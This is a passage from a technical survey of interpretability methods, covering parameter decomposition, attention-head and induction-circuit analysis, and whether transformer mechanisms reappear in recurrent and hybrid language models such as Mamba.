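SPD recovered the weights in the simpler toy network almost exactly and worked on a three-layer version of the 100-function network, where APD had failed. The two methods gave different results on the one-layer version. APD had split the matrix after the neurons into 100 components, roughly one per function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all active together, which amounts to a single block.

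Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is right and blame a badly chosen k for APD's. They may well be correct, since SPD reproduced the original computation more closely. But they say they were unsure beforehand what the matrix's true mechanisms were. If the right answer is unclear in a network with 50 neurons, it will be much harder to check in a language model.

SPD is also sensitive to its settings. When β₃ was too small, many subcomponents were active for one function, and when it was too large, the output errors grew. Results for the multi-layer networks also varied with the random seed. Bushnaq and colleagues think β₃ needs much less precise tuning than k, which is plausible because k directly fixes the number of active components.

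### Language models

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) had to modify SPD to suit transformers. SPD's importance networks process one token at a time, so they give the same score to both occurrences of "bank" in a sentence even if only one affects the next word. Christensen and Smith added a small attention layer so that the scores could depend on context.

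They first decomposed a two-layer transformer trained to find an earlier marker token and copy the token after it. SPD found one subcomponent in each query and key matrix, as expected for a two-step copying circuit. They then applied SPD to GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and the other about Tiger Woods and golf. SPD marked 96 subcomponents as active. Suppressing one or two of these in the first MLP made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other. Two sentences are far too few to show how the model stores facts in general.

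In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds masks found by searching for the strengths that do the most damage. It also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, so that unrelated mechanisms are less likely to be merged. VPD split 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use and an average of 205 were active per token.

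The table gives the decomposed model's prediction loss. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

Using only the important subcomponents therefore gives a model about as good as the original was after an eighth of its training. Much of what the original learned later is missing. Sparse dictionaries have a similar problem. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a comparable figure of 10% for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, though comparisons between such different models are rough.

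The decomposition held up less well against a search for damaging masks. After 20 search steps, the KL divergence between the original output distribution and the new one was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25 (identical distributions have a KL divergence of zero). Masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore ruins the output. The researchers reply that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, which is reasonable up to a point, because thousands of negligible disturbances can add up if someone aligns them deliberately. But this doesn't settle how much robustness a decomposition needs before researchers should trust it.

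VPD avoided feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, VPD still used between 6,500 and 7,000. They also compared VPD with transcoders, sparse dictionaries that predict a layer's output from its input. VPD had clearly lower loss for the same number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective, but not when both used the same one. The transcoders still did worse than VPD when tested on an objective they hadn't been trained on.

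### Attention without heads as units

The results on attention are the most relevant to choosing between general and specialised tools. In the second layer of the 67-million-parameter model, most query and key subcomponents had substantial weights in several of the six heads. One head mainly attended to the previous token, and a researcher working head by head would probably have called it the previous-token head. But VPD found a query subcomponent and a key subcomponent that together produced this behaviour in several heads. Removing their interaction destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had much of it.

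A general tool found structure that a tool built around attention heads would have split. This is good evidence, at least for this small model, that a head can be the wrong unit of analysis even in a transformer.

But the researchers needed a detailed account of attention to recognise it. Write the query at position t as Σ u_c (v_c·hₜ) and the key at position i as Σ u′_d (v′_d·hᵢ), where h is the input to the layer. The attention score before scaling is then

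qₜ·kᵢ = Σ_c Σ_d (v_c·hₜ)(u_c·u′_d)(v′_d·hᵢ)

A query subcomponent affects the attention score only in combination with key subcomponents. The layer had 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, which makes 720 pairs per head. The model also rotates queries and keys according to the distance between tokens, so one pair can raise attention to nearby tokens and lower it for distant ones. Bushnaq and colleagues used a general decomposition method, but developed two new measures specific to attention to interpret these interactions.

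### Larger models

VPD's developers announced it in a LessWrong post, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, where they called parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The model they had decomposed was about 40,000 times smaller than Kimi K3.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on single matrices from larger transformers. They gave a language model five texts, four on which one component was active and one on which a different component was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

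| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 37% | 20% | 22% |
| VPD with a local loss | 43% | 25% | 24% |
| Activation-supported decomposition | 68% | 62% | 57% |

The last row is the paper's own method, which trains a sparse dictionary on the residual stream together with the weight components. Each dictionary feature switches one component on or off. The active components must reproduce the output of their weight matrix, which gives a more direct training signal than the output of the whole model. On Qwen-3-8B, removing the components chosen for a feature affected that feature, relative to others, 6.7 times as strongly as removing random components. For VPD, the ratio was 0.9.

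These results raise serious doubts about VPD at scale, but they come from a rival method's developers, who decomposed one matrix at a time instead of a whole model. VPD also has many settings, and its own developers might have found better ones. However, VPD's scores on the two larger models stayed near chance even when Cao and colleagues tried a stricter definition of "active" that favours it.

Their solution is also somewhat less general, because it needs a suitable site for the dictionary. They chose the residual stream, which Attention Residuals have already changed in K3. They dropped VPD's losses for matching the weights and for removing unimportant parts in any combination, because these had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. Parameter decomposition may therefore scale best when it relies partly on activations.

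Memory is no longer the main obstacle. A subcomponent of a 768 × 768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. Together, VPD's subcomponents take two to five times as many numbers as the matrices they decompose, whereas 38,912 full APD components would take about a trillion. Training still takes a lot of compute, because each step runs the model with masked weights and the search for damaging masks adds further runs.

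### Recurrent layers and reused weights

Braun and colleagues called their approach "architecture-agnostic" and proposed using it to compare mechanisms in convolutional networks, transformers and state space models such as Mamba. The claim is well founded for the basic idea, but it is untested on language models other than transformers, and none of the toy networks in these studies is recurrent.

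SPD and VPD are also less general than APD in that they decompose only matrices, while recurrent layers have other parameters too, such as the filters of Mamba's short convolution. APD's components can in principle include any parameter, but its simplicity penalty still depends on the rank of matrices, and therefore on how the network is divided into layers.

The analysis of query and key pairs should carry over to the simplest recurrent layers. In a layer that only adds and fades, the value from token i contributes to the output at token t in proportion to

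αᵢ₊₁ ⋯ αₜ (kᵢ·qₜ)

This contains the same product of query and key as attention, with a fading factor in place of the softmax. The delta rule is harder. If a later token j writes with β = 1 and nothing fades, the factor for token i becomes

(kᵢ·qₜ) − (kᵢ·kⱼ)(kⱼ·qₜ)

Pairs of key subcomponents now interact too, and each further write adds more products of these pairs. A researcher would need new measures for these layers, just as Bushnaq and colleagues needed them for attention.

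Removing a subcomponent has different effects in different layers. Christensen and Smith point out that an attention layer with no active query or key subcomponents still attends equally to every token, so it isn't switched off. In a recurrent layer, a query of zero returns nothing from the state. But if the layer computes β with a sigmoid, as is common, removing everything that feeds into the sigmoid leaves β at 0.5, so each new value still half replaces the old one. Counts of active subcomponents are therefore hard to compare between architectures.

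Reusing weights causes a further difficulty. Transformers already apply the same matrices at every token, and VPD handles this by predicting a separate importance for each position. A looped model also reuses them at every pass through its block. If a subcomponent matters in only one of eight passes, a single importance per token would have to mark it as necessary in all eight. Predicting a separate importance for each pass would solve this, but the decomposition would still treat a subcomponent as one object even if it had different functions in different passes. Even without loops, Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs that some subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along their direction or against it.

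## Attention-head analysis and what it needs

Unlike parameter decomposition, attention-head analysis treats each head as a unit. It uses the head's Q, K, V and O matrices to determine which tokens the head attends to and what it copies from them. It is the most developed transformer-specific tool, but also among those that lose the most in a recurrent layer.

### Reading a head's weights

In the notation used for a transformer layer, and leaving out the scaling by √d, a head computes

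score of token i at token t = (Qhₜ)·(Khᵢ) = hₜᵀ (QᵀK) hᵢ

output at t = Σᵢ wₜᵢ (OV) hᵢ

Elhage and colleagues study two matrices per head, the query-key matrix QᵀK and the output-value matrix OV, instead of Q, K, O and V separately, because those four are partly arbitrary. For example, doubling Q and halving K changes every query and key but none of the attention scores.

In a one-layer model without MLPs, researchers can express both matrices in terms of tokens by using E, the matrix that embeds tokens, and U, the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. The table EᵀQᵀKE gives a score for every pair of current and earlier tokens. The table UOVE gives the effect of attending to a token on the logit of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each table has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers have to search for large values or summarise the rest. But apart from the effects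 of position, the tables describe what the head does on any text.

They also explain some odd errors. When a head attends to "keep", what it writes doesn't depend on the current word. So a single head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such cases in the weights of their one-layer models.

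### Two heads that form an induction head

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. For example, it predicts "Voss" after "Mira Voss met Mira". The head has to attend from the second "Mira" to "Voss", but the embedding of "Voss" contains no information about the token before it, so a head in an earlier layer has to add that information.

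Suppose a first-layer head always attends to the previous token. Write e(x) for the embedding of token x and M for this head's output-value matrix. After the first layer, the stream at position i contains

hᵢ = e(xᵢ) + M e(xᵢ₋₁)

Let W be the query-key matrix of a head in the second layer. If the query uses only the current token's embedding, its score for position i is

e(xₜ)ᵀ W e(xᵢ) + e(xₜ)ᵀ W M e(xᵢ₋₁)

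The term with M compares the current token with the token before position i. If W and M together give a high value only when the two tokens match, the second head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head changes another's keys. The second head's output-value matrix then only has to copy xᵢ to the output.

In the example, let a match add 5 to the score and everything else add nothing:

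| Position | Token | Added by the first head | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mira | nothing | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | Voss | "after Mira" | 5 | 98.0% |
| 3 | met | "after Voss" | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | Mira | "after met" | 0 | 0.7% |

Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in a two-layer model without MLPs. To measure how strongly one head reads from another, they multiplied the two heads' matrices and compared the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. Only one first-layer head had a substantial connection to the second layer. It mostly attended to the previous token, and the connection ran through the keys. If the explanation is right, the combined query-key matrix should also match tokens with themselves, and the output-value matrix should copy them. Both matrices should then have mostly positive eigenvalues. They did in all the induction heads, though positive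 eigenvalues alone don't prove copying. The heads even worked on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help.

They used ablation to test an effect that this account left out. In principle, a second-layer head can also copy what a first-layer head has already copied, and many weak chains of this kind might add up. They froze all attention patterns, measured how much these chains contributed to the model's predictions, and found only a small effect.

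Activation patching could have shown that the two heads matter on a chosen set of prompts. The weights also show how the heads work together, which lets researchers predict their behaviour on new kinds of text. This is the main advantage of head analysis over general tools. Parameter decomposition also uses the weights, but Bushnaq and colleagues needed a similar analysis of queries and keys to interpret its components.

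Analyzing attention heads by multiplying their matrices works less well in ordinary transformers. MLPs hold about two thirds of the parameters and many heads interact with them, so multiplying the matrices of two heads leaves out much of what happens between the heads. The two best-known studies of heads in ordinary transformers relied mainly on interventions and attention patterns.

### The indirect-object circuit and retrieval heads

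In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. They identified 26 of the model's 144 heads as involved in this task and sorted them into seven groups. Some heads detect that "Tom" occurs twice, others keep later heads from attending to "Tom", and another group copies the remaining name.

This circuit became the standard example of head analysis, but it is less definite than the list of heads suggests. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that take over when researchers remove the main name-copying heads, so ablating one head can understate its importance. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed that how much of a behaviour a circuit seems to explain depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

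Retrieval heads are attention heads that copy facts from a long text into the answer. Wu, Wang and colleagues described them in 2024, using tests in which a model must find one fact (the needle) in such a text. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of their definition, in which a head retrieves at a given step if its largest attention weight falls on a token of the needle and the model then generates that token. Wu and colleagues averaged over many texts and obtained a small, fixed set of heads for each model. Lin and colleagues examined each generated token separately and found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads retrieved at an average step, but 238 of the 1,024 did so at least once. Masking the heads that retrieved at each step damaged retrieval far more than masking the same number of fixed retrieval heads.

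Their own numbers suggest that a larger fixed set includes nearly all the heads active at a typical step, although they conclude that it misses most of them. They measure overlap by dividing the number of shared heads by the number of heads in either set, and report 0.35 for the top 20 fixed heads and 0.12 for the top 100. With 13 active heads, 0.35 means that about 9 of them are in the top 20, and 0.12 means that about 12 are in the top 100, which is a tenth of the model's heads. The measure falls only because the fixed set grows. These counts are estimates from averages. The results still fit a stable group of retrieval heads, though the group has more than 20 members and different members are active at different steps.

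### Why a head attends to a token

Anthropic's first attribution graphs held attention patterns fixed, so they showed what attention heads copied but not why the heads attended to a particular token. In one example, the text mentioned Aunt Sally and later ended with "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku completed it with "Sally". The graph showed only that the model had copied the name from its earlier occurrence.

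Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled this gap. They use sparse dictionaries to write the stream as a sum of features. If feature f has strength a_f(t) at token t and direction d_f, the attention score becomes

score = Σ_f Σ_g a_f(t) a_g(i) (d_fᵀ QᵀK d_g) + terms for biases and reconstruction error

Each term is the contribution of a pair of features, one at the current token and one at the earlier token. Splitting each link in the graph into the contributions of individual heads helps identify which heads are worth examining. The split requires a dictionary at every layer, because the number of routes through several heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features.

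The Sally example resembled the two-layer mechanism. Some heads moved information about "Aunt" to the token "Sally", and other heads then used it to find that token. The scores of the heads that moved it came mainly from pairing a first-name feature at "Sally" with a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the token before, not just from the tokens' positions. The heads that found "Sally" responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for names of aunts and uncles from these heads' keys, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. Induction in a large model apparently keeps the two-step structure but can match on meaning as well as on identical tokens.

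The method also produced an unexpected result. When the model answered questions such as whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others did so if they didn't. The model didn't seem to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it. Changing "yellow" features to "red" ones in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads helped to check simple sums.

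These explanations account for a token's score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of other tokens. In the table above, a score of 5 gives "Voss" 98% of the attention. If another token also scored 5, "Voss" would get only 50%, even though every term in its own score would be the same. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of competing tokens, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter.

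Two other methods look for the relevant directions in the queries and keys themselves. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to a token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits the query-key space into parts and measures how much of an attention score those parts leave unexplained. All three methods need queries and keys, even when the dictionary they use is a general tool.

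### Using head analysis to build a hybrid

In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (June 2026) used head analysis to help design a partly recurrent model. They started from Qwen3-1.7B, a transformer with 448 heads, and replaced three quarters of the heads with Gated DeltaNet. Most hybrids use either attention or recurrence throughout a layer, but HydraHead can use both in the same layer.

To decide which heads should keep full attention, researchers ran the model on pairs of prompts that differed only in the correct answer. They patched one head's output at a time, holding later heads' outputs fixed so that those heads could not compensate, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They then traced which earlier heads fed the important ones. In long-text retrieval, patching reduced the preference by at least 1% for only 29 heads (6.5%), which were scattered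 across many layers.

The table compares ways of choosing the heads that keep attention. The retrieval columns show accuracy in finding one fact or choosing among several. "Longer" means texts of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens.

| Heads that keep attention | One fact, up to 32,000 tokens | One fact, longer | Several facts, longer | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same positions in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 13.7 | 28.7 |
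| Random within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 | 17.4 | 27.9 |
| Random across the model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 5.3 | 26.2 |
| Most important within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 16.0 | 31.9 |
| Most important across the model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 25.9 | 31.7 |

Choosing the most important heads across the whole model clearly worked best for retrieval. But Tan, Chen and colleagues used the same five kinds of retrieval task to choose the heads and to test the result, so the benefit on other tasks may be smaller. On reasoning, this method scored about 3 points higher than the fixed choice.

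They also kept attention in only one in eight heads, with at least one in each layer. This version scored slightly lower on retrieval than a hybrid that kept attention in a quarter of its layers (an average of 54.3 versus 55.6), but almost 10 points higher on hard reasoning. The two models used different recurrent mixers, so the choice of heads explains only part of the difference.

Knowledge about transformers therefore helped in moving away from them. The measurements came from patching, a general tool, but the decision to patch individual heads came from research on transformers. Head-based tools would also suit a hybrid built this way better than you would expect from its share of attention, because it keeps the heads that matter most for retrieval.

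### Weaknesses that do not depend on a new architecture

Attention weights can be misleading even if transformers remain in use. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace studied mostly recurrent text classifiers with an attention layer on top. The attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient-based measures of a word's importance, and very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had constructed the alternative weights separately for each text, which didn't show that a trained model could produce such weights consistently. They added that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. Their reply weakens the claim that the weights are arbitrary, but it doesn't show that a large weight means a token is important.

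A token's attention weight might not show how much the head depends on that token. In the induction example, the head gives "Voss" 98% of its attention and the first "Mira" only 0.7%. Yet without the first "Mira" there would be no match, and the head would not single out "Voss". Elhage and colleagues consider attention weights straightforward to interpret when a head acts alone, but not when it depends on other heads.

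How much a head moves from a token also depends on the length of that token's value vector. A head that puts 90% of its attention on a token with a value of length 0.1 and 10% on one with a value of length 5 moves 0.09 from the first token and 0.5 from the second. This is common, because heads often put most of their attention on a token with a tiny value when no token is relevant. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the value corrects for this, but not for dependence on other heads.

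A function may also be spread over many heads. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on 3 to 10% of all heads to stop induction in the Sally example. They suspect that other heads start attending when some stop, because when they froze the rest, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many. In a much smaller model, Bushnaq and colleagues found attention to the previous token distributed over several heads. These results suggest using groups of heads, or directions shared between them, as units of analysis.

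### Changes within the attention family

Findings about attention can change even when every layer still uses attention. Most current transformers use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Some newer models use it only in layers with windowed attention and omit it from full-attention layers. In *Shifting Mechanisms* (September 2026), Enouen and Galhotra studied how such choices affect the way a model retrieves items from a list.

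Suppose a prompt says that the cup is in box B, the hat in C, the pen in A and the key in D, and asks about the key. In another prompt the hat comes first and is in box A, and the question is about the hat. The researchers take activations from the end of the second prompt and patch them into the first. The answer then reveals what information they carried:

- B, the first box in the original list, means the model looked up a position.
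- C means it looked up the word "hat".
- A means it used a direct pointer to the answer.
- D means the patch had no effect.

Enouen and Galhotra divided the number of positional answers by the combined number of answers that used the word or the pointer. They tested 22 models on 29 tasks, with 20 entries per list. The ratio was at least 0.59 in all 13 models that used rotary encoding uniformly and at most 0.53 in all nine that varied the position encoding between layers. The gap between the two groups is narrow, and seven of the nine models with varied encoding belong to Google's Gemma family, so other features of Gemma might contribute to the difference.

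A controlled comparison provides better evidence. It used three models with 665 million parameters, all trained on 100 billion tokens with the same settings.

| Design | Positional ratio | Position found by a probe | Retrieving several values | Choosing among similar keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, rotary | 0.30 | 94.8% | 35.0% | 84.6% |
| Half the layers windowed, all rotary | 0.40 | 91.6% | 44.0% | 75.4% |
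| Half windowed, no encoding in the full layers | 0.14 | 82.7% | 80.8% | 57.4% |

Removing the position encoding from the full-attention layers lowered the ratio, but windowed attention alone did not. With the encoding removed, the model became much better at collecting all relevant values but worse at telling similar keys apart. A study of the rotary model's attention heads could therefore mislead researchers about a model that differs only in its position encoding.

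Three hybrids with recurrent layers didn't show the same shift. The ratio was 0.72 for Qwen3.5 4B, 0.60 for Granite-4.0-H 1B and 0.59 for RecurrentGemma 2B. Granite is the most interesting of these because its attention layers, like those in Kimi K3, have no position encoding. Its Mamba-2 layers may supply information about order instead. But almost half the answers from Granite and RecurrentGemma fitted none of the three mechanisms. These models might retrieve information in another way, or their small size might explain the poor fit, since 43% of the answers from Qwen3 1.7B, an ordinary transformer, didn't fit either.

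The test patches the residual stream and needs no attention heads, so Enouen and Galhotra could run the same procedure on the hybrids. With this general tool, they learned how far a finding about attention extends, which they could not have done with head analysis in the recurrent layers.

### Writing a recurrence as attention

Researchers can recover part of an attention pattern from a recurrent layer. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024) did this for the original Mamba in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, and applied explanation methods designed for attention to the result. The same approach works for the gated delta rule. Write Aⱼ = αⱼ(I − βⱼ kⱼ kⱼᵀ) for what token j does to the existing state. The update is then

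Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ Aₜ + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

Substituting the same formula for Sₜ₋₁, then for Sₜ₋₂ and so on, gives the output as a weighted sum of values, just as in attention:

Sₜ qₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ vᵢ, with aₜᵢ = βᵢ kᵢᵀ Aᵢ₊₁ ⋯ Aₜ qₜ

The numbers aₜᵢ form a table with one row per token. Computing the whole table takes time that grows with the square of the text's length, but a researcher who needs only one row can start from the query and work backwards through the text once.

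For the earlier example with the values 10, 20 and 30, the query k₁ has these weights:

| Rule | Value 10 | Value 20 | Value 30 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 28 |
| Delta rule | 0.64 | −0.48 | 0.60 | 14.8 |
| Attention | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 10.4 |

The unrolled weights show exactly how much of each value reaches the output. Researchers can display them like an attention pattern and use them for direct logit attribution by token. If they hold the weights and any output gate fixed, they can also trace linear effects through the layer, as the first attribution graphs did through attention. Output-value analysis carries over fairly well too, although a short convolution often mixes neighbouring tokens before the recurrence.

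Unrolling extends query-key analysis only to layers that just add to their state and let it fade. With the delta rule, the value 20 gets a weight of −0.48 even though its key is perpendicular to the query. The weight comes entirely from the third token, whose key overlaps both the query and the key for 20. In softmax attention, by contrast, the ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on the query and those two keys. A table of scores for pairs of tokens therefore can't describe a delta-rule layer, because the tokens in between also affect the weights.

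Negative weights also make the table harder to interpret. The weight of −0.48 is a side effect of a correction that the layer made while storing the third token, and doesn't mean that the layer is selecting for the opposite of the second. Unrolling also can't show whether a recurrent layer has learned anything like an induction head, which requires experiments. As with attention weights, a large unrolled weight shows that a value reached the output, but only an intervention can show whether the model used it.

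## How much transformer knowledge reappears in recurrent and hybrid models

Researchers have now run many of the experiments needed to find out whether recurrent layers learn what attention heads learn. These experiments test the universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues proposed for image networks. For language models with different token mixers, it helps to ask about three levels of similarity separately:

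- Features: do the models represent the same properties of a text?
- Algorithm: do they get from the text to the answer through the same steps?
- Components: does the same kind of part, such as an attention head, carry out each step?

Models can share features and an algorithm but implement them with different components. Researchers could then use their knowledge of transformers to decide what to look for in a new model, but they would still have to work out which components contain it.

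### Features in Pythia and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared the features of two small models, the transformer Pythia-160M and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24.

They then ran both models on a million tokens and recorded how strongly every feature responded to every token. For feature i in Pythia, the similarity score is

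similarity(i) = max over all j of corr(aᵢ, bⱼ)

Here aᵢ lists the strengths of Pythia feature i over all tokens, and bⱼ lists those of Mamba feature j. The score is 1 if the strengths of some Mamba feature have a perfect positive correlation with those of the Pythia feature.

Two transformers that differ only in their random seed don't learn identical features, so Wang and colleagues measured that difference too. They also trained a second set of dictionaries on the same Pythia model to see how much the dictionaries themselves vary.

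| Pythia's features compared with | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| New dictionaries for the same model | 0.81 |
| Pythia trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed. For over 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba was about as good as the best match in the other Pythia model. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth, so a feature from layer 5 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one around layer 10 of Mamba's 24. A comparison with RWKV gave similar results. Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba had almost nothing in common, so comparing neurons one by one would have missed the similarity.

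The score can overstate how similar the models are. Mamba has twice as many layers, so it has twice as many candidate features, which raises the chance of a good match. Also, most scores close to 1 belong to simple features that respond to a single token, which any two models that process the same tokens are likely to learn. Features with more complex meanings usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8.

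But the score can also be too low. Suppose two features respond to the same two tokens out of a million, one with strengths 4 and 1 and the other with strengths 1 and 4. Their correlation is only 0.47. Wang and colleagues suspect that this explains many of the middling scores, because features with the same theme can respond most strongly to different examples of it. The results are good evidence that simple features reappear when the architecture changes. They provide much less evidence about abstract features, and none about features that the dictionaries failed to find.

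### Induction with a convolution

Wang and colleagues also looked in Mamba for an equivalent of the two attention heads that complete "Mira Voss met Mira" in a transformer. They used path patching, a form of activation patching in which a replaced value can affect the output only along chosen routes.

Most of the effect went through the recurrent state of layer 17. This layer's short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, combines "Mira" and "Voss", and the layer writes the result into its state. When "Mira" appears again, the layer retrieves "Voss" from the state. Both models link neighbouring tokens and later use the first to find the second, but the transformer needs attention heads in two layers, while Mamba uses a convolution and a recurrent state in a single layer.

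Mamba also stores the pair one token later than it has to. The convolution could combine "Mira" and "Voss" as soon as the model reads "Voss", but the pair enters the state at the next token, "met". Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one motif and don't know why it arises. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found the same shift when Mamba stores names in indirect-object sentences, so it isn't limited to repeated pairs.

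### Associative recall in several architectures

In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025), Arora, Rathi and colleagues asked how widespread these mechanisms are. They used associative recall, in which a model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", then sees "C" again and has to answer "3". They trained small models from scratch on texts with 32 pairs each, and varied only the token mixer and the settings.

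To locate the mechanism, they replaced the relevant key with a different token, which made the answer wrong. They then restored the original vector at one position in the second layer's input. If restoring it at the value ("3") corrects the answer, the first layer must have moved information about the key to the value, as in a transformer's induction circuit. If restoring it at the final "C" corrects the answer, the first layer has already finished the lookup.

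The table gives the average probability, in percent, that the widest models assign to the correct answer. The Based architecture combines short convolutions with linear attention, and DeltaNet uses the delta rule without fading.

| Token mixer | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at value | Restored at final key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100 | 5 | 100 | 4 |
| Based | 99 | 7 | 99 | 7 |
| Mamba | 90 | 5 | 5 | 90 |
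| DeltaNet | 85 | 1 | 1 | 85 |

By this test, Based works like a transformer, while Mamba and DeltaNet do everything in the first layer. This difference was hard to detect from the models' accuracy.

Arora and colleagues then patched inside Mamba's layer. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task reasonably well, the first layer's convolution moved the key to the token after the value, the same off-by-one motif. Mamba failed to learn the task if the convolution was missing or covered only one token. The agreement with Wang and colleagues is reassuring because they studied a model trained on ordinary text, while Arora and colleagues studied tiny models trained on an artificial task.

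Whether Mamba uses the same algorithm as a transformer depends on how strictly one defines that algorithm. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Arora and colleagues define induction as two stages, linking the key to its value and then retrieving the value, and conclude that Mamba performs it. Most of their Mamba models don't perform induction under a stricter definition, which would require the model to store the key at the value's position and to use two layers. The looser definition is more useful for predicting what a model can do, while the stricter one is more useful for deciding where to patch it.

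The mechanism can also change even when the token mixer stays the same. In a second task, associative treecall, a grammar generates the text, and the key and value can be several tokens apart, so a fixed convolution can't always link them. Most architectures still used the same mechanism as before, and Mamba did best overall. But when Arora and colleagues removed Mamba's convolution, it learned two-layer induction and stored the key at the value's position, as a transformer does. The widest of these models gave the correct answer an average probability of 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based. "Recurrent" is therefore too broad a category to predict the mechanism, which can depend on a short convolution that summaries of an architecture often leave out.

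### Gathering and aggregating in large recurrent models

Those experiments used tiny models. In *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) studied pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in which the model has to name the letter of the right answer. This takes both knowledge and retrieval, because the model has to connect the answer it selects with its letter.

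The study found two kinds of head that work together to answer multiple-choice questions. A gather head collects the content of each answer option at the option's last token. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the end of the prompt compares these summaries and passes on the right one. Earlier work described similar heads in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter transformer.

Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, still scored 66% after the last 14 of its 32 layers were removed, along with all but one head in each of the last two remaining layers. Removing either of those two heads as well reduced the score to about 25%, which is chance, but did not affect scores on six tests of general knowledge. The complete model depends less on these heads. Given a dictionary with 20 entries, it retrieved the right value 85.6% of the time, compared with 76% without the gather head and 62% without the aggregate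 head.

Two recurrent models, Llamba and Falcon-Mamba, used the same mechanism. Bick and colleagues treated the models' recurrences as tables of weights between tokens, much like the unrolled weights described earlier, and looked for the gather and aggregate patterns in them. Restricting the important heads to these patterns did not lower the MMLU score. But the patterns were blurrier than in Llama, and the recurrent models needed more heads. When all but a few aggregate heads were removed from the final layer of the shortened models, Llama kept 98% of its score with one head, Llamba kept 95% with two, and Falcon-Mamba kept 86% with four.

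Falcon-Mamba is better evidence than Llamba that recurrent models learn this algorithm on their own. Llamba is a Mamba-2 model that its developers trained to imitate Llama-3.1-8B layer by layer, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same layers as Llama's, so it may have simply copied the mechanism. Falcon-Mamba is not a copy of Llama, but it is only one model, and it is the weakest of the three at aggregation.

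Another experiment shows how much the component matters even when the algorithm is the same. Bick and colleagues built a recurrent copy of Llama by training each layer separately to imitate the original. It scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. Restoring the original attention in one layer, which contains two aggregate heads, raised the MMLU score to 50%. For most other layers, the same change made no difference or lowered the score. A recurrent layer can aggregate, but less well than attention, which suggests that a model with both would use attention for this step.

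### Attention does most of the lookup in hybrids

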